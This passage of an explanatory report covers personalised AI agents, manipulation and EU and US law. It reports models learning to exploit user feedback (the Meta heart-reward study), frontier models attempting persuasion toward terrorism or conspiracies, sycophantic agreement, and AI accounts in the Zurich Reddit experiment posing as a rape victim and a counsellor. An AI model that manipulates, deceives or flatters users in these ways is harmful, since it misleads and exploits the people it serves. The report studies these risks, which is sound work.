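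Critics can also point out that companies combine approval with other training signals, such as accuracy and safety, which should limit the damage. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such a mixture on real users of Meta's assistant in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which replies users would give a heart, and combined its scores with scores for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They then compared models trained with different weights on the heart score, using at least a million prompts for each.

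The model with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but they remained rare, rising from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A model with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The model also began saying goodbye to users who didn't want to leave, because people often send a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. This is more silly than harmful, and it is the opposite of what companion chatbots do when they delay goodbyes. Still, it shows that a large model can learn to exploit real users' feedback even when its training also rewards helpfulness and safety.

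More worryingly, the reward model sometimes lowered the scores of justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the other scores to correct for this. They didn't report whether the trained model treated vulnerable users differently.

Meta and OpenAI each trained a shared model on feedback from many people, as did Williams and colleagues in their simulation. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if a company trains a separate add-on for each user. Such a system wouldn't need to identify vulnerable users, because anyone who rewarded harmful encouragement would be training their own assistant to give more of it.

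## How could personalised agents spread harmful values or political views?

An assistant that learns from one person's approval could learn to endorse that person's prejudices, just as it could learn to endorse their drinking. Experiments have found that agents can change people's political opinions and strengthen their false beliefs, but have not shown that agents can change anyone's values for long.

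Harmful values are those that lead people to hurt others or themselves. They include support for political violence, contempt for an ethnic or religious group, and self-destructive norms, such as the idea that eating very little shows strength of character. Factual beliefs are not values, but they can support harmful ones. For example, someone who believes that a religious minority is plotting against the country may come to hate its members. Most of the evidence concerns factual beliefs like this one.

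Partisan views are a separate case. Wanting lower taxes or stricter border controls isn't harmful in this sense, and much of democratic politics is people trying to change each other's minds. People also disagree about which partisan views do damage, so a company that trained its assistant to discourage those it considered damaging would be taking a side. A better objection, which applies whichever party gains, is to an agent's methods, such as hiding who pays for its arguments or exploiting a user's known fears.

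An operator could tell a personalised agent to spread a view, and the agent could fit its arguments to each user. An agent could also strengthen a belief that a user only half holds by agreeing with it. Or many small adaptations over months could change what a user wants, without anyone planning it.

### Will models argue for extreme positions?

Leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with serious crimes, but many have agreed to persuade other people to commit them. The research organisation FAR.AI measures this with its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval. In each test, a model receives a position, the user's first message and an instruction to win the user over by building on the user's own reasoning. Another model then judges whether the reply attempts persuasion. The positions range from "cake is better than pie" to recruitment for terrorism. In August 2025, even the model that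 attempted persuasion least often did so in about a quarter of the plainly harmful cases.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test in February 2026 with newer models.

| Model | Attempts to persuade on plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (older model, for comparison) | 35% |
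| Gemini 3 Pro | Almost all |

Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion in about 90% of cases when set to reason briefly, but in only about 25% when set to reason at length. Toning down the instructions lowered the rate to 75%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were far less strict about conspiracy theories and arguments for undermining human control, refusing only 15–20% of those requests.

The low scores show that companies can train models to refuse. But the test measures whether models will try to persuade people, not whether they succeed, because researchers can't ethically try to convert real people to terrorism. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models. Kowal and colleagues think it was probably also better at manipulating, but the error bars in Google's results are too wide to tell.

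Conspiracy theories offer a safer way to test whether a model can spread harmful views. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to a model that argued either for or against the theory. In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the model to lie.

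A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version was about as persuasive in both directions, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers asked it to. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked them. It may have seemed more collaborative because it affirmed an idea they already found plausible.

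When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracies much less when arguing for them, by 4.6 points, but still lowered it by 11.0 points when arguing against them. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. After a second conversation in which the AI corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. A malicious operator would leave out the accuracy instruction, choose a model that complied, and not arrange a correction.

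### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested how well AI could persuade people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who reconsider their opinion award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

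The researchers, who remained anonymous, described their method in a draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three types of reply:

- Generic replies used only the text of the post.
- Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a language model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
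- Community-style replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The software generated 16 candidate replies to each post. For the generic and personalised replies, it used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. A model then judged the candidates in a knockout tournament, and an account that appeared to belong to an ordinary user posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers said one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

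| Type of reply | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users' replies | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personal data made little visible difference, much as in the largest political experiments. If the three groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for the 1.2-point gap between personalised and generic replies would run from about −7 to +10 points. This means the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

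The gap between AI and human replies is much larger, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers posted only the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure covers direct replies of every quality. They also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to, because those posts were later deleted. If users who changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates would be too high. A delta also records only what someone was willing to concede in a debate that day, often about a subject such as teachers' pay, rather than a lasting change in their values.

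The AI accounts also lied about their identities. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a planned prompt that barred the models from lying about facts but let them make up a persona and past experiences. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another comment accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. That accusation seems hard to reconcile with the researchers' defence, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, that none of the comments advocated harmful positions.

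### The outcry and what followed

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quoted Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, and asked whether its users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

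According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The moderators also say the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again.

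After the moderators complained, the committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. It declined to oppose publication because it judged that the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish, and stopped using the data. Reddit removed the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that Reddit was also increasing its efforts to verify that users are human.

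The draft summary presents the experiment as evidence that AI accounts can blend in, since no forum user said they suspected AI had written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public. A platform can see signals that readers can't, such as how an account behaves.

### Who appears to be speaking

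The moderators later released an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a Llama model to label all 1,532 of them and found that 67.2% either targeted an identity or adopted one. The comment referred to characteristics such as religion, age or politics in 46.1% of cases, and the supposed writer claimed an identity in 42.9%. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have.

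Jaidka and Ahmed argue that personalisation now affects who appears to be speaking, as well as who receives which message. An agent that inferred a reader was a veteran could pose as another veteran. An ordinary political advertisement tailored to veterans couldn't do this as easily, because it has a visible sponsor.

The archive doesn't identify which comments were personalised, so it can't show that the Zurich accounts chose their personas this way. In the published examples, the targeting label also covers comments that mention teenagers or American tourists because the debate was about them, so 46.1% probably overstates how often the AI used facts about the person it was answering. Nearly all the AI comments claimed some authority, whereas earlier studies of the forum found that most human counterarguments claimed none. Those studies looked at different threads, which weakens the comparison.

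### Real influence campaigns

People who run influence campaigns already use language models. In 2024, OpenAI said it had stopped five attempts to misuse its AI for deceptive activity, according to a Reuters report that Jaidka and Ahmed cite. They note that such campaigns, even those that failed to gain traction, have generated comments and fake personas. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on further Russian and Iranian operations. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention.

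These reports are weak evidence that tailored agents don't work, because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. A campaign that ran an open model on its own computers would never appear in ChatGPT's logs, and outsiders would have more trouble finding private conversations than public comments.

An assistant that isn't designed to deceive can also spread propaganda if it repeats what it finds online. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

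### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

The same abilities can help people abandon false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the reasons each person gave for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

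*Science*, which published the study, attached an expression of concern to it in 2026. According to the notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (Phelan), the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size, which the journal was still checking when it published the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the main finding in two experiments of their own.

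In these conversations, the AI mostly tailors its arguments by answering the particular claim that someone makes. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested whether also appealing to the person's values makes the AI more persuasive. The participants were 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. An AI that tailored its arguments to each person's values reduced confidence in those claims, but not significantly more than one that tailored only the information.

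Changing a belief may sometimes change an attitude too. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, 1,224 Americans who believed such a theory either discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or joined a comparison group. The conversations reduced belief in the theory, and people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI can reduce contempt for a group. An agent promoting the same theories could plausibly have the opposite effect, but testing this would be unethical unless researchers corrected the beliefs immediately afterwards.

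Support for violence has proved harder to study. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. People who discussed their own conspiracy theory about the event with an AI lowered their belief in it by about 7 points out of 100 more than people who discussed something else with the AI. In the Kirk experiment, the conversations did not affect support for political violence, but that support was already very low, so it had little room to fall.

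### Agreement and help with writing

An agent can strengthen a user's views even if no propagandist instructs it to. Models learn from feedback to agree with users, and remembering a user's opinions can make them agree even more. For example, a man might tell his assistant after an argument with a neighbour that immigrants are ruining his street. If the assistant sympathises and remembers the remark, it might describe later local news in a way that fits it. He would then mistake his own passing opinion for independent confirmation.

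Some evidence suggests that agreement makes people more certain of their judgements. Jaidka and Ahmed cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems endorsed users' actions substantially more often than other people did. This endorsement made users more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a relationship. However, the experiments concerned personal disputes, which may not be a good guide to how people form political views.

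Writing assistants can influence opinions less visibly, because the user produces the text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote with AI suggestions, and interviewed 19 of the writers. People often read a suggestion before they had worked out what they thought. They then focused on deciding whether to accept it, and developed the idea it contained. They didn't notice the influence, and they felt fully in control because they could edit the text.

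The paper builds on earlier experiments in which writing with an AI changed both the views people expressed and the opinions they held afterwards. An AI could use a profile to match a person's usual style, making its suggestions more acceptable and making it even harder to tell which ideas came from the software. The study did not test this, but it is a plausible extension of the findings.

AI writing help can mislead readers about a writer's opinions even when those opinions haven't changed. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without help from a leading model, and 11,091 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones had involved AI. The help distorted readers' impressions of the writers and their views. If many people wrote this way, they could form mistaken ideas of what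 others believe.

The influence can also push people towards neutrality rather than extremes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. An assistant that made everyone's writing more neutral would change political debate, though few people would call neutrality a harmful value.

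### Do small changes add up?

Gârbacea describes "preference laundering", a gradual process in which long interaction makes a system's own objectives part of what its users want. The system can then be presented as giving people what they asked for. Gârbacea also warns of the opposite problem, value lock-in, in which an agent satisfies someone's present tastes so well that they never have a reason to reconsider them. For example, a teenager might not outgrow extreme views if the agent never challenges them.

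Whether small changes in a user's opinion add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conversation moves the user's opinion by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and that a fixed share of the accumulated change fades before the next conversation.

| Share that fades between conversations | Total change after 200 conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 20 points |
| 1% | 8.7 points |
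| 10% | 1 point |

At 10%, the total levels off at 1 point, because as much of the effect fades between conversations as each one adds. An experiment that measured only one conversation would find the same tiny effect in all three cases. The table also assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction, and that users don't tire of the argument or hear the other side.

The debunking studies suggest that some changes in belief fade slowly. But they measured beliefs about facts after a single focused argument, which people may remember better than a slight bias in everyday answers. Later effects on other beliefs were also inconsistent. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking AI were less likely to see a cover-up in a second attempt. A month after the Kirk experiment, they were no less likely than others to believe in a conspiracy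 behind a later attack on a church, although their general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

Gârbacea considers the risks manageable if companies let assistants adapt their style, tone and emphasis to each user, keep facts and safety rules the same for everyone, and add safeguards for topics that involve values. But emphasis can also influence users' choices. The chatbots that steered readers towards sponsored books did so partly by stressing the drawbacks of the alternatives, and an assistant could do the same with political parties without stating anything false.

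None of these studies tracked people's values over months of using an agent that leaned in one direction. The unpublished results on moral dilemmas from the four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI may help a little. A longer trial would need a comparison group whose agent didn't lean, because people's values change anyway as they grow older, make new friends and react to the news.

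## What does European law forbid?

The AI Act bans manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. Older laws on data protection, online platforms and unfair selling restrict many of the methods in the experiments, and they would often be easier to use, though the AI Act carries the largest fines. European law does not ban AI persuasion or personalisation as such. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has proposed new rules for agents that buy things on people's behalf.

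A hypothetical case shows how these laws differ. A man in the EU is behind on two credit cards and has told his shopping assistant so. He asks where he could borrow €3,000 to pay them off over two years. He qualifies for a loan at 12% a year, which would cost about €390 in interest, but the assistant doesn't mention that loan. Instead, it recommends one at 30% from a lender that secretly pays the assistant's owner a commission, and tells him he could stop worrying tonight. He would pay about €1,030 in interest on this loan, €640 more than on the first.

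### The two bans in the AI Act

Among other practices, Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, prohibits harmful manipulation (point (a)) and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities (point (b)). Both prohibitions apply to anyone who puts such a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so the assistant's owner could be liable even if another company made the model.

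| Element | Point (a) | Point (b) | The loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | The assistant hid the cheaper loan and the commission, and used his worry about debt |
| Behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort it materially | The same | He borrows at 30% instead of 12% |
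| Decision | The technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide differently as a result | Not a separate requirement | He chose without knowing about the cheaper loan |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to a person or group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to a person | €640, and a higher risk of default |

These conditions are cumulative, according to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. If a regulator can't prove all of them, the ban doesn't apply.

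Subliminal techniques work below a person's awareness, for example through images that appear too briefly to notice, so the loan recommendation would have to count as manipulative or deceptive to be banned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or because those techniques earn better human feedback. On that reading, a deployed chatbot that had learned to target gullible users, as the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation did, could break the law even if nobody had instructed it to. However, the guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*),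 and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

Ordinary personalised advertising does not by itself breach the ban on manipulation. The guidelines don't treat advertisements tailored to a user's preferences as inherently manipulative, and the Act's preamble protects common commercial practices that comply with other laws. The assistant's owner would probably not have breached the ban if the assistant had labelled the 30% loan as sponsored and shown the 12% loan beside it. Presenting the more expensive loan as impartial advice comes much closer to deception.

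To show that the assistant changed the man's decision, a regulator would need to know what he would otherwise have done. Nobody can know this for certain about one person, but the company's records might show how often similar customers chose the more expensive loan when they saw both. A regulator could also run an experiment like the one in which chatbots promoted books.

Point (b) suits this case better because it doesn't require a manipulative technique. Under the European Commission's guidelines, temporary circumstances, including over-indebtedness, can count as a specific economic situation. One example is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in desperate financial trouble. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it, although exploiting a lonely person could still fall under point (a). This exclusion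 seriously limits the protection point (b) gives users of companion chatbots, many of whom are lonely but not poor, disabled, very young or very old.

Significant harm is probably the hardest element to prove. The Act sets no minimum amount, and under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can also add up over time. Losing €640 would be a nuisance to a wealthy borrower, but it could make someone who is already behind on payments miss more of them. The company could reply that he might have defaulted on the cheaper loan too. The regulator could best answer with evidence that borrowers like him default more often at 30% than at 12%, since the Act requires only that the harm be reasonably likely.

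### Penalties and enforcement so far

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the provisions on fines six months later. Wider enforcement of the Act by the Commission and national authorities began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). By early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine for AI manipulation or for exploiting vulnerabilities. The lack of fines is weak evidence of compliance, because evidence of violations is mostly in private conversations and many countries were late in choosing an authority to enforce the Act.

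The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026. The Council, which represents national governments, gave the final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes postponed many duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They also banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The two bans on manipulation and exploitation stayed in force.

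### Reusing what someone confided

Under the GDPR, a regulator could object to the company's use of the man's data without having to prove that he lost anything. Companies may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not reuse them for incompatible ones. If the man mentioned his debts to get help with a budget, using that information to pick loan advertisements for him is a different purpose, and the company would normally need his consent. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Meta could not rely on its own commercial interests to personalise advertising without consent. The need for consent may be why OpenAI's first advertisements in most of Europe were unpersonalised.

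The GDPR is stricter about sensitive data, including data about health, religion, sexual orientation and political opinions. A company generally needs explicit consent to use such data, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to sensitive facts inferred from other data. Debt isn't on the GDPR's list, so the woman's insomnia gets stronger protection than the man's missed card payments, even though a lender would find the payments far more useful.

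People can also object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling, and the company must then stop. This right is absolute, but it helps only those who realise that an assistant's advice is marketing.

Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that the GDPR's transparency rules on automated decisions have the same threshold. Most advertisements don't meet it, but the EU's data protection authorities give an example in their guidance that might. Someone in financial difficulty keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans and goes further into debt. This is very close to the loan case, except that a single recommendation is weaker evidence than a series.

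Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In two cases, authorities fined companies that profile users or offer them companionship, without having to show that the companies had manipulated anyone. In 2024 the Irish authority fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing members' behaviour and targeting advertisements without a valid legal basis. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million after finding that the company had no proper legal basis for using people's data and had failed to keep children out.

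The GDPR's weakness is that it regulates how companies handle personal data but not how they persuade people. The chatbots in the book experiment steered people without needing a stored profile. A company could obtain valid consent to use everything a customer tells it and still give that customer dishonest advice.

The rules may also loosen. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package from November 2025 that would amend the GDPR and the EU's cookie rules to reduce companies' costs. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, July 2026) reported that industry found the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

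### Are chatbots covered by the Digital Services Act?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places three relevant bans on online platforms. They may not use interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. This covers many dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. They may not target advertisements by using sensitive data to profile people. They also may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

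Under the DSA, an online platform stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. A private conversation with an assistant reaches only one person, so a standalone chatbot probably falls outside all three bans. A shopping assistant inside a marketplace is more likely to be covered as part of the platform's interface. Even there, the ban on manipulative interfaces excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's main law on unfair selling already covers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this as a gap legislators left deliberately.

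The Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" if more than 45 million people in the EU use it each month. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. A designated search engine must assess and reduce the risks it poses to consumers, elections and users' mental health. But the three bans apply only to platforms, so designating ChatGPT as a search engine would not extend them to it.

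In December 2025 the Commission issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, partly for selling blue ticks that misled people about which accounts it had verified. Everyone could see the ticks, but only the man and the company might see the assistant's loan advice.

### Unfair selling

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is probably the best existing remedy for the loan. It covers any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based, and the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls it a "general safety net". A regulator only has to show that a practice is misleading or aggressive and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It doesn't have to show significant harm.

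The assistant's owner may breach the directive in at least two ways. Hiding the commission could be a misleading omission, because traders must reveal their commercial intent unless it is already obvious. The directive also treats it as always unfair to take payment for ranking products higher in search results without clearly disclosing it. That rule arguably covers an assistant that answers a question with a list of products.

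The assistant's use of the man's debts is the other problem. When deciding whether a practice is aggressive, a court considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A regulator would have a good argument that this happened, because the assistant has a record of his missed payments and promises that he could stop worrying tonight. The company couldn't easily claim that it didn't know about something stored in its own memory system. In a 2024 case about a lender that sold insurance with its loans, the Court of Justice also accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

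Borrowers have some extra protection. A revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders and credit intermediaries to tell people when an offer is personalised by automated processing. A similar rule requires sellers of most other products to tell customers when a price has been personalised this way. But neither rule prevents lenders or sellers from charging someone a higher price.

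Enforcement is slow because it depends mostly on national authorities. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned. The case over Tinder's pricing ended in 2024 without a fine, after Tinder promised to inform users more clearly.

### Political messages

A political party that paid to have an AI assistant promote its policies would be subject to the EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which took effect on 10 October 2025. The advertisement must carry a label that identifies the sponsor. The party may target people online only with data that those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. Even with consent, it may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions. A paid campaign therefore could not lawfully use the Zurich researchers' method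 of guessing Reddit users' politics from their old posts.

Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect. The regulation covers messages published for political actors or designed to influence a vote, so it does little about an assistant that unintentionally favours one side because of its training or agrees with whatever its user believes.

### The code of practice for large models

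The AI Act also places duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

The code requires signatories to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers. The definition mentions personalised targeting, long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. As part of their own safety frameworks, signatories must evaluate their models for this risk, decide what level is acceptable, reduce the risk where necessary and report to the Commission's AI Office.

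A model could pass an assessment of its effects on a whole society and still recommend a bad loan to one indebted man, especially if a shopping site had told it to. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but it is not yet law. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add nearly 20 new duties. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force.

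Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) singles out Article 26 of the proposed Act, which covers software that can make contracts for consumers. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, none, or only some, such as those above a price limit. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a purchase or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, considers the rules on agents the most innovative part of the proposal. The disclosure duty is supposed to stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents".

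If the sleepless woman's assistant could order the supplement as well as recommend it, it would have to reveal the commission and wait for her approval. Disclosure had little effect in the experiments, so this might not change her mind. The rule might do more by changing companies' incentives, because an agent funded by commissions would have to keep stopping to ask for approval, while one funded by subscriptions could buy things without interrupting its user.

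Article 26 wouldn't help the indebted man, because it excludes financial services. He would have to rely on the general rules on unfair selling, which the proposal keeps and improves by widening the definition of vulnerable consumers. The current directive defines them by "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The proposal would add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement.

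Other articles would affect assistants too:

- Article 10 would ban manipulative interfaces for every trader, not just online platforms, and so close the DSA's gap for chatbots that sell things.
- Article 12 would extend the DSA's bans on profiling minors and using sensitive data for advertising to other traders.
- Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are likely to harm people whom the trader is reasonably certain are minors or vulnerable.
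- Article 17 would require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI.

In certain cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

### Too little law, or too much?

Many critics think the law still misses common forms of exploitation. One gap is harm that is small for each person. Suppose an assistant persuades 2 million users to spend an extra €4 a month on sponsored groceries. Each user loses €48 a year, which is hardly significant harm, but together they lose €96 million. Point (a) of the AI Act mentions harm to a group, so a regulator could try to add the losses together. That argument is harder under point (b), which mentions only individuals. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, but a regulator would still have to find the practice.

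The definition of vulnerability is also disputed. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that tiredness, loneliness or money trouble can make anyone temporarily vulnerable, and that companies can detect these states and adapt to them. Before the proposal appeared, the DSA Observatory (2026) had called for the law to say that a company breaches the care it owes consumers if it exploits such weaknesses or its own data advantage. In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include this ban, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

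Domínguez de Olazábal also objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves, much as cookie banners do. The Commission considered turning addictive features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in.

Industry groups make nearly the opposite complaint. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The technology trade group CCIA Europe warns of several authorities policing the same conduct under different laws (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). It also fears that companies would have to monitor people's behaviour to identify who is vulnerable, which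 would conflict with the GDPR's limits on collecting data. A German online retailers' association complained that traders can't know whether an advertisement's audience includes vulnerable people (APA-OTS, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel*).

The complaint about monitoring is fair for a shop that sees only an order and an address, but much weaker for an assistant whose memory already records that the user is behind on the rent. Under Articles 12 and 13, traders also need not process extra data to identify minors or vulnerable people.

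The complaint about overlap is stronger. The loan alone could involve a data protection authority for the use of data about his debts, a consumer authority for the hidden commission, a financial regulator for the credit terms, and whoever enforces the AI Act for the harm. Even with this division, a company could face four investigations over one recommendation, or none if each authority left the case to another.

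## What do the United States, China and other countries require?

The American federal government relies mostly on one general consumer law that is much older than AI. States have added laws, most of which protect children from companion chatbots or restrict personalised pricing. China has gone further on emotional manipulation by forbidding it for users of all ages.

### What the FTC could do about a personalised agent

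Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

If the sleepless woman lived in Ohio, the FTC would have a fairly simple deception case, because her assistant presented a paid promotion as impartial advice. It wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended to mislead her. If the company targeted people who sleep badly, the FTC would consider how a reasonable member of that group would have understood the advice.

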